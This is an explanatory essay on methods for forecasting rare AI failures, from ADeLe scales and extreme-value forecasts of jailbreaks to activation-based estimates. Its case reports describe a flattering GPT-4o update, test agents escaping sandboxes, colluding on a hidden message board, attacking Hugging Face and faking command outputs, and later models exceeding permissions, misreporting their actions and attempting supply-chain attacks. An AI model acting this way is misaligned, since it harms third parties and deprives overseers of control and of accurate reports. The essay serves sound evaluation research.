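Kinne is right that nobody can calculate bias without a correct answer for comparison. If a benchmark's answer key follows an outdated medical guideline, a model that always follows the same guideline will appear to have no error. Hägele and colleagues accept that they need well-defined targets. Variance is less of a problem, because researchers can measure how much answers differ without knowing which is correct, as Hägele's team did for open-ended safety questions. Kinne's evidence for drift is also thin. She cites recalls of AI medical devices, which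 show that devices can pass a regulator's checks and fail later, but not that their answers drifted.

Her stronger objection is that inconsistent results don't show that a model lacks a consistent goal. A burglar who gets into only half the houses he tries has the same aim each time. The study gives good evidence that errors become more erratic on hard tasks, but weaker evidence for its prediction about wrong goals.

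### Testing beyond the average

People who favour behavioural tests can reply that the hospital's problem was the average score, not the test. The testers had enough information to distinguish the two chatbots without looking inside either one.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The method first rates what a question demands of whoever answers it, using 18 scales that each run from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long it takes. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

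The language model GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A puzzle about someone's false belief might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of five people (the rank correlation averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Zhou and colleagues next measured each model's ability on each scale. They plotted the model's success rate against the level of demand, leaving out questions that demanded more on any other scale, and defined its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Its accuracy on the relevant questions was 62%, but would fall below 40% if a tester added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones. Its ability would stay at 4.3, because it would still succeed at the same rate at each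 level.

A tester can predict and explain a failure by comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

To make more precise forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical predictor for each of 15 language models. The predictor takes the ratings of a question and estimates the model's chance of answering it correctly. They compared these predictors with a version of Llama that they had trained to make the same forecast from the text of the question. They also tested the predictors on tasks and whole benchmarks left out of the training data. The figures below are AUCs, averaged across the models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

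| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama trained on question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| The model's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average score predicts success on individual questions no better than guessing because it assigns every question the same chance of success. Forecasts based on ADeLe ratings stay well above guessing even on an unfamiliar benchmark. They were worse for some of the strongest models. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for o1, which reasons at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute the overall decline mainly to gaps in their collection of questions, including a shortage of very hard ones.

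These results count against the broad claim that behavioural tests can't predict failures on inputs nobody has tested. Any predictor that uses a model's activations should have to beat ADeLe, which needs only the questions and the marks. But the new benchmarks in this experiment were sets of questions with correct answers, and GPT-4o had to rate each question before the predictor could forecast the result. ADeLe has no scale for flattery or deceit, so it could not have predicted either. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding scales for propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe scales in research on measuring propensities.

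ADeLe is also better at explaining failures on hard questions than on easy ones. If a chatbot gets a child's dose wrong because the calculation requires more arithmetic than it can manage, its ability profile will show this. But if every demand of the question is far below the chatbot's abilities, the profile doesn't explain the mistake, and these are often the mistakes that people most want explained.

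Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, make a broader case for studying how AI agents (models that take a series of actions) reach their results. In one of their examples, two agents repair a faulty program, and both repairs pass every check. One agent has fixed the underlying fault, while the other has written special answers for the cases that the checks cover. In their notation, M is the score and φ is the property that the tester cares about, such as the agent's strategy. If agents A and B satisfy

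M(A) = M(B) but φ(A) ≠ φ(B)

then the score can't identify the property. The tester needs another measurement that differs whenever φ differs. For the two repairs, she could look at how much code each agent changed, or see whether its program works on cases that the checks left out.

The example is hypothetical, but Cherep and colleagues also cite real ones. Simulated robots that could only switch their motors fully on or fully off scored as well as robots with finer control, but moving this way could damage a physical robot's hardware. In another experiment, Cherep and other colleagues intercepted the web pages that shopping agents visited and changed one detail at a time, such as a price or rating, so they could tell what caused an agent to choose a product. Without examining activations, they found that the agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to every detail tested.

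Cherep and colleagues still see a need for mechanistic research alongside such tests. They suggest that behavioural tests can identify a pattern, and interpretability researchers can then find out how the model produces it. This seems sensible, since a researcher who knows that shopping agents overreact to ratings has a much better idea of what to look for inside the model. However, this approach relies on test designers to discover new failures. For example, D'Amour and colleagues found that their classifiers differed on pixelated photographs because someone had already thought of testing them on such images.

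Research on mechanisms would contribute more if it also helped testers decide what to test. A researcher who found that chatbot B ignores a patient's age when it calculates a dose would know to test it on children, even if the original test included none. D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image classifiers would be a good trial of this approach. Researchers could examine the classifiers' weights and activations and predict which would do worst on pixelated photographs before anyone ran the test. The standard scores were almost useless for predicting this, so even moderately accurate predictions would be an improvement.

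## Estimation experiments: failures too rare to appear in a test

A model that passes 1,000 tests may have come close to failing some of them. A language model's answers are partly random, so a harmful request that it refused once might succeed on another attempt. A tester who records only the refusal doesn't learn how likely the request was to succeed. If she measures that probability for each request, she may be able to forecast failures before she has seen any.

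### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer to it shows a given behaviour. A tester can estimate it by sending the same query many times. If 3 of 1,000 answers contain harmful instructions, the elicitation probability is about 0.3%. If the behaviour is giving one specific answer, the tester can instead calculate the probability by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token of that answer.

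Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. As users send more queries, the worst of them tends to be worse. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A rising line through the raw probabilities would eventually go above 1, which is impossible for a probability. The score has no upper limit. A probability of 0.1% has a score of −1.93, 1% has −1.53, and 50% has 0.37.

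Now let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores,

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. They find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. If Q(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then S is 1/n at that point, so −ln n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

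(The preprint prints this with −b, which doesn't follow from the previous step.) The forecast probability is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. The largest value in a big sample tends to follow one of three distributions, whatever the rest of the sample looks like. Jones and colleagues assume it follows one of these, the Gumbel distribution. They give some reasons to expect this, but the best support is the accuracy of the forecasts.

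A straight line in the scores means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a tester finds that the top query in 100 elicits a failure with probability 0.1%, and the top query in 1,000 with probability 1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5, and she can extrapolate by dividing by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase.

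| Top query in | −ln p | Chance of eliciting the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% (forecast) |

She has not seen a query that works more than once in 100 attempts, but she should expect one query in 100,000 to work about once in eight attempts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

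The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested its Claude models from 2024. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from small samples of these requests and checked the forecasts against much larger samples. They usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, because this takes little computation.

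Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. (By the rule of three, 900 pass/fail results with no failures could only have bounded the failure rate at about one in 300.) In a wider set of experiments on the single worst query, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, forecast too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are a serious fault in a safety test, because a developer who trusts one may release a model that she should have held back.

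The average error in forecasts for the worst query was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with a factor of about 250 for the bell curve. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were much better than those from 100, as expected of a method that relies on only ten points.

The total risk depends on all the queries people send, not just the worst one. If 100,000 people each send a request that works once in 10,000 attempts, about ten of them will succeed, even though no single request looks dangerous. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

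A smaller experiment used a more realistic measure of failure. The researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a failure if it contained a key term from the harmful instructions, however the model worded the rest. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The team also looked at failures that nobody was trying to cause. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model when building a product. They asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. On questions where no prompt in the test had made the model favour the bad option, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. The advantage is modest, and a model's answers to multiple-choice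 questions may differ from what it would do with real tools.

The forecasts, like the rule of three, assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source. They extrapolate to more queries but not to different kinds of queries, so a forecast based on a test without past-tense requests would not predict failures caused by the past-tense trick. Attackers change their methods when the old ones fail, so the assumption is least reliable for the users a developer worries about most. It also fails when a model behaves differently under test.

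Even when the queries come from the right source, Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. A developer who goes from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones needs the straight line to hold for a further factor of a thousand. She also has to specify the behaviour before she can measure its probability. The method is therefore useful for rare failures of a known kind, where it is a demanding standard for white-box methods to beat.

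### Estimates that use activations

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out a related problem that they call low-probability estimation. Given a model and an exact description of its inputs, the task is to estimate the chance of a particular output when that chance is too small to measure by plain sampling. Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tries to predict what neural networks will do by analysing their internal computation.

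The researchers used transformers with one, two and four layers, small enough that the true probabilities could be found by brute force. The inputs were random strings of a certain type, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. A "failure" was a harmless event in which the model's top prediction for the next token was a chosen token. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and input type, and picked tokens whose true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

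One approach was importance sampling, in which the tester makes the failure more common on purpose and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that contain a certain word, and the word appears in one prompt in a million. The tester writes 1,000 prompts and puts the word in half of them. The word is now 500,000 times as common as in real use, so she counts each failure as 1/500,000 of a failure. If she sees 300 failures, her estimate is

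300/1,000 × 1/500,000 = 0.6 in a million

In practice she doesn't know which word matters. Wu and Hilton used gradients to find promising inputs. Gradients measure how much a small change to each part of the input would affect how likely the model is to produce the chosen token. Calculating them requires access to the model's weights, but no understanding of what they do.

In their other approach, they recorded the activations just before the output for many inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They then combined the first part of every record with the second part of every other, and counted how many of these artificial combinations would produce the chosen token. With 65,000 records, this gives about four billion combinations. They did this because a failure may need two unusual conditions at once. If each occurs in one input in 1,000, a tester with 10,000 inputs will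 see each about ten times but will probably never see both together. She can still estimate that they coincide once in a million inputs, provided they are independent. If one condition makes the other more likely, her estimate will be too low.

Importance sampling gave better estimates than the activation-based methods, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still thought activation-based methods deserved more work, because importance sampling is useful only if the search finds an input on which the model fails. Recombined activations can reveal a risk even when nobody can find such an input.

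In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and range of probabilities, and found a problem with Wu and Hilton's comparison. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, where Wu and Hilton's scoring formula has no value. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A tester couldn't do that in practice, because the true probability is what she is trying to find.

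Parulekar and Liu also tried a new method, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six steps in a row, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a collection of activations similar to those that real inputs produce, and measures how close each comes to producing the chosen token. It discards the furthest and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others, then repeats this with a stricter cutoff until some activations produce the token. Multiplying the shares that passed each cutoff gives the estimate.

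The new method's estimates were centred closer to the truth, but their errors varied more from token to token. Estimates from recombined activations were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

### Underestimates and false alarms

Which of these two methods is better depends on what mistakes cost. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p with the formula

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

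The scoring rule gives a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. Squaring the error, measured in powers of ten, would penalise both equally.

| Method | Average squared error in powers of ten | Average on Wu and Hilton's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Half its estimates ten times too low, half ten times too high | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| All its estimates 20 times too high | 1.7 | 2.0 |

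The scattered method scores better when the score penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, and the cautious one scores better when it penalises underestimates more. Parulekar and Liu saw the same reversal in their experiments. When they penalised both errors about equally, the new method beat recombined activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, recombined activations did better.

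A developer deciding whether a model might help someone make a weapon should probably prefer the cautious method. But if she is screening thousands of minor faults and can investigate only 20, estimates that are always too high will waste her time. She should choose the penalty before she sees the results, since otherwise she could pick whichever favours her preferred method.

These experiments differ greatly from that developer's problem. The inputs were strings of independent random tokens, unlike conversations, and the models had at most four layers. The hurdle method may reach activations that no text a user could type would produce. The smallest "true" probabilities are also uncertain, because a probability of one in a billion is calculated from about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than a safety guarantee.

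Neither team compared its estimates with the kind of extrapolation that Jones and colleagues used, so it isn't clear that estimates from activations would be better than estimates from outputs. The two approaches could also be combined. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change, as in importance sampling. This needs far fewer samples to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful answer to a particular request. Forecasts from outputs use elicitation probabilities measured by repeated sampling, so this method could greatly reduce the sampling they need.

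### Proofs that understanding makes shorter

An estimate can be wrong even if it was calculated correctly. A proof would remove that doubt for the inputs it covers. The obvious way to prove that a model is accurate is to run it on every possible input, but this is feasible only if there are few inputs.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs of a model's performance by studying how the model works. They trained a small transformer to pick the largest number from a list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers between 0 and 63. Suppose the model gives the most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A prover could then check that the larger number always gets more attention across the 4,096 pairs, and that the model copies each of the 64 numbers correctly.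 She would also have to limit how much the smaller numbers can interfere. These few thousand calculations could replace millions of runs.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained with 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound, meaning a guaranteed minimum accuracy closer to the model's real one.

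*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a way to test a proposed explanation of a model. A program takes the explanation and the model's weights and calculates a worst-case bound on the model's accuracy. Because the program checks everything against the weights, the bound is true even if the explanation is bad, though it may then be useless.

An explanation of a real network is never complete. Some of the computation has no pattern that a prover can exploit, so she has to assume that it does as much harm as possible. The resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Suppose each layer could double any error it receives, and the explanation of each layer is off by at most 0.01. The possible error is 0.01 after one layer and 10.23 after ten, about a thousand times as large. In practice many errors would cancel out, but she can't count on this without proving it. She may end up proving only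 that the model's accuracy is at least 0%. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up as a key obstacle to using the method.

Another obstacle is that people had to write the proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to construct a proof automatically, in principle, from a crosscoder, a tool that reconstructs the activations of many layers from a single set of features. The researchers tried this mainly on a small language model that writes simple stories. They got meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers, but the errors were too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

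The proof assumes that a single feature determines what each neuron does, so much of the error came from features acting together. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer, the new crosscoder retained 63% of the performance that its full set of features recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the proof's assumption less unrealistic, but a useful proof about even this small model still needs considerable work.

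For a general-purpose chatbot, the prover would also need to define exactly which inputs the proof covers, because she can't list every conversation the way she can list every set of four numbers.

### Estimates from weights alone

Recent work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a compromise between sampling and proof. Its researchers try to calculate how a network behaves from its weights, without running it on any input, and accept an approximate answer. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that it had reorganised its research around outperforming random sampling. The paper also introduces the conjecture behind this work, the matching sampling principle, which holds roughly that analysing a network's computation can always give estimates at least as good as sampling.

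A single artificial neuron shows why this might be possible. Suppose the neuron outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, and its inputs follow a standard normal distribution. Averaging 10,000 random outputs typically gives an estimate that is off by about 0.006, but we can calculate the exact average on paper as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

A network is harder because each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and they no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, keep track of the averages, of how the neurons vary together, and of further corrections for departures from the bell curve. They update these quantities layer by layer until they reach the output. (The lead author is a different Wu from Wu and Hilton's.)

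The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests the method on networks made only of MLP layers, with up to 256 neurons per layer and between 2 and 12 hidden layers. The largest had about 850,000 weights, whereas a large language model has billions. In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had a squared error about 1,000 times smaller than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight, the most detailed versions began to do worse than sampling. The paper acknowledges that its unoptimised programs often take longer to run than sampling, even when they use less arithmetic.

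The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would need. Plain sampling with that many samples is nearly useless for events much rarer than one in 5,695. Their method's estimates were typically within 30% of the true probability for events 100 times rarer than that, or about one in 570,000.

However, these networks were untrained, with random weights, so they did nothing useful and had no failures to predict. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) explains that its method starts from a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it, whereas training can make particular complicated departures important. The researchers hope to watch a network during training and note each piece of structure as it appears, but one of them writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group doesn't yet fully understand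 a single non-trivial example of this.

He also discusses a limit that would remain even if the method worked on trained models. No analysis of a chatbot's weights can show how often people ask it for help with homework, so researchers would have to measure that from real use. The method would still help with a known but rare input, because the developer could calculate how the model handles it without waiting for it to turn up in a sample. It would help less with kinds of input that the developer doesn't know about and can't describe.

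*Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 essay by ARC's executive director, notes that anyone can measure what share of a set of randomly generated maths problems OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves by running it on them, but nobody can predict that share by analysing how the model works. The director sees about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, the group may well find out within a year.

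## Case reports: failures that testing missed, and failures it caught

To forecast how often a model will fail, a developer has to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI's tests missed two serious problems, one in 2025 and one in 2026, largely because they did not score the behaviour that went wrong. Tests of two later models did score that kind of behaviour, and found a problem in each.

### An update that users liked too much

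In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on a Thursday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

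OpenAI had tested the update in several ways. It ran sets of questions on maths, coding, conversation and personality, as well as safety tests that mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with everyone else's.

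Results on the question sets generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

No test before release scored sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The sycophancy may even have appeared as a success in the A/B test, since people often like being agreed with. If so, a larger trial would only have made the wrong result more convincing.

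In an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to how it trained the update. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn high rewards, and the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

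This explanation is plausible, but the postmortem reports no experiment that tests it, such as retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, and no analysis of the model's activations. Restoring the old version ended the failure, but it also removed every suspected cause at once, so it couldn't show which ones mattered.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. This is much simpler than studying the model's internal mechanisms, which wasn't necessary to prevent a repeat. A probe for flattery would have required the same foresight as a test for flattery. Internal evidence would have helped more than tests only if it could have shown that something important had changed in the new version before anyone thought to check for flattery.

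### An attack that began inside a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit flaws in software. In the benchmark, ExploitGym, an AI agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out the most its models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet.

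The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

To investigate, OpenAI invited researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used a shared software service as a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

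The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but believed the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

The benchmark's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

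This was another unanticipated failure, but unusually, it happened during the test. ExploitGym measures whether an agent can exploit a flaw, but doesn't score what else the agent does along the way, so even a perfect record of flags would not have shown the attack on Hugging Face.

METR also found small-scale concealment in about 7% of the transcripts, where agents had faked the output of some of their own commands. OpenAI found little evidence that agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated scorer. Nothing suggests that they behaved well in tests and saved their misbehaviour for real use, which would have made this a concealed failure.

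OpenAI also failed to act on several warnings before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had been leaving one another notes since May, and late that month an internal team noticed some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, security staff traced unusual network activity to agents that were using the message board during an ExploitGym run, but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI found that the leaders responsible for handling incidents in early July hadn't understood what the message board meant. Neither better tests nor better knowledge of internal mechanisms would have solved that problem.

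### What the transcripts could explain

METR relied mainly on the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents did. The transcripts included each agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Most transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, whose judgement they often found unreliable.

OpenAI also reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from the model's training. It found that during one training run, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment increasingly often and were sometimes rewarded for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication also became more common. OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together.

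Neither organisation lists activations among its main sources of evidence. METR could not have studied the main model's activations, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and blocked access to it. How the behaviour arose in training was also outside METR's remit. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

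Even so, the chains of thought showed much that a score would not. One agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal of solving the task. This makes it unlikely that the agents failed to notice the boundary. But a model writes its chain of thought much as it writes an answer, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced its actions.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises other systems during ExploitGym tasks, then ran it with the instructions and software that its customers' models normally have. In preliminary results, the tendency fell by a factor of more than 100. This is useful evidence about when the failure occurs, and OpenAI got it without looking at activations. But it doesn't explain why the model compromised other systems so much more readily without those instructions and software.

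OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may be true, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring, which may still miss the next failure.

### Failures that tests caught

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It made this decision because, in internal tests, the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking first and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, according to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and other news reports. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe. Neither article gives a failure rate,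 so outsiders can't tell how far short of OpenAI's standard the model fell.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at complex tasks and less likely to give up on them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. So results from a test that scored only completed tasks would have supported releasing it. Persistence had contributed to the trouble at Hugging Face too. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was hard to make a model keep going despite obstacles without overstepping its instructions.

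The same behaviour might have been an unanticipated failure a year earlier. But by August, OpenAI had promised more tests for unauthorised actions, deception and failures to respect boundaries, which are roughly the problems found in GPT-6.1 Astra. It isn't clear whether those new tests caught the problem. Testers detected the failure, but OpenAI still has to find out what caused it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a related finding about an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same day. Before the model's release, AISI had put it in simulated computer networks and watched for supply-chain attacks, which nobody had asked it to carry out. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with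 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra attacked even after being told that anything not on a list of permitted targets was off limits.

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. The only evidence about causes is again what the model wrote. It sometimes wrote that an action was outside its permitted scope, then went ahead anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

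OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence included a simulation of tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, compares OpenAI's result with the attempted attacks.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
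|---|---|---|
| Serious warnings in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 |
| Runs with a completed attack in AISI's simulations | 29.2% | 6.3% |

GPT-6 Astra looks about twice as safe in OpenAI's simulation and between four and five times as dangerous in AISI's test. Both results may be correct, because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI simulated 54,218 ordinary tasks, and GPT-6 Astra set off a serious warning in about one in 1,600. AISI built situations in which an attack would be tempting, which may be very rare in ordinary work. OpenAI's result is therefore the better guide to how often a programmer will have trouble, and AISI's is the better guide to what the model might do in an unusual situation. Socket also notes that GPT-6 Astra set off fewer warnings overall than its predecessor but more for searching for passwords and other credentials, a weakness that the total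 hides, as it did with the two medical chatbots.

AISI and OpenAI's testers caught these problems because they had decided beforehand that exceeding instructions counted as a failure. They also gave the models tools and long tasks, which created chances to overstep, and examined what the models did on the way to a result. Comparison with an earlier model made deterioration easier to see.

The failures were easier to catch because they were common. At a rate of 29.2%, ten runs have a 97% chance of including at least one attack. If a failure occurs in one task in 1,600, a tester needs about 4,800 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The models also failed openly, which testers can't count on if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

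Catching a failure doesn't necessarily stop a launch. OpenAI did release GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards that AISI's tests had left out.

### Replaying real conversations

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in real use. The obvious way to narrow it is to test models on real user requests.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers take conversations that people have had with an existing model, remove one of its replies, and get the new model to write a reply at the same point. The share of bad replies is their forecast, which they can compare with what happens after the release.

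OpenAI researchers tested replay on GPT-5-series models, tracking 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. The main results cover behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In 8 of 11 cases, replay estimated the new rate better than assuming the old rate would continue. It also beat estimates based on prompts designed to be challenging in all 4 cases where the two were compared. It correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*.

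These figures are promising, but there are few of them. If replay were no better than assuming the old rate, it would still win at least 8 of 11 comparisons about 11% of the time, and 4 of 4 about 6% of the time. The choice of cases also puts assuming the old rate at a disadvantage, because the rates had all changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, so the old rate was bound to be wrong by at least that much. The choice is reasonable, since a developer most needs to know about large changes. But these comparisons don't show how often replay would raise a false alarm about a behaviour that had hardly changed.

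Another advantage of replay is that models show signs of suspecting a test about as often as they do in real use, and much less often than in conventional tests.

The method would probably have been more useful for the sycophancy episode than for the attack on Hugging Face, because sycophancy can show up in a single reply and OpenAI had plenty of conversations to replay. But realistic questions don't guarantee that anyone will recognise a bad answer. Someone would still have had to grade the replies for sycophancy, or notice it without being told to look. The researchers do search for new kinds of misbehaviour, and The Decoder reports that they found some.

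Agents are harder to test this way, and the researchers call agents that use tools the hardest case. An agent's next step depends on the files, websites and programs it finds, but a recorded conversation contains only what the old agent found. The researchers use another model to imitate the missing responses. Such an imitation seems unlikely to have included a message board that nobody at OpenAI had designed, or hundreds of other agents that would join an attack.

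Replayed conversations can miss rare failures, as any sample can. The researchers present the method as a supplement to conventional tests.

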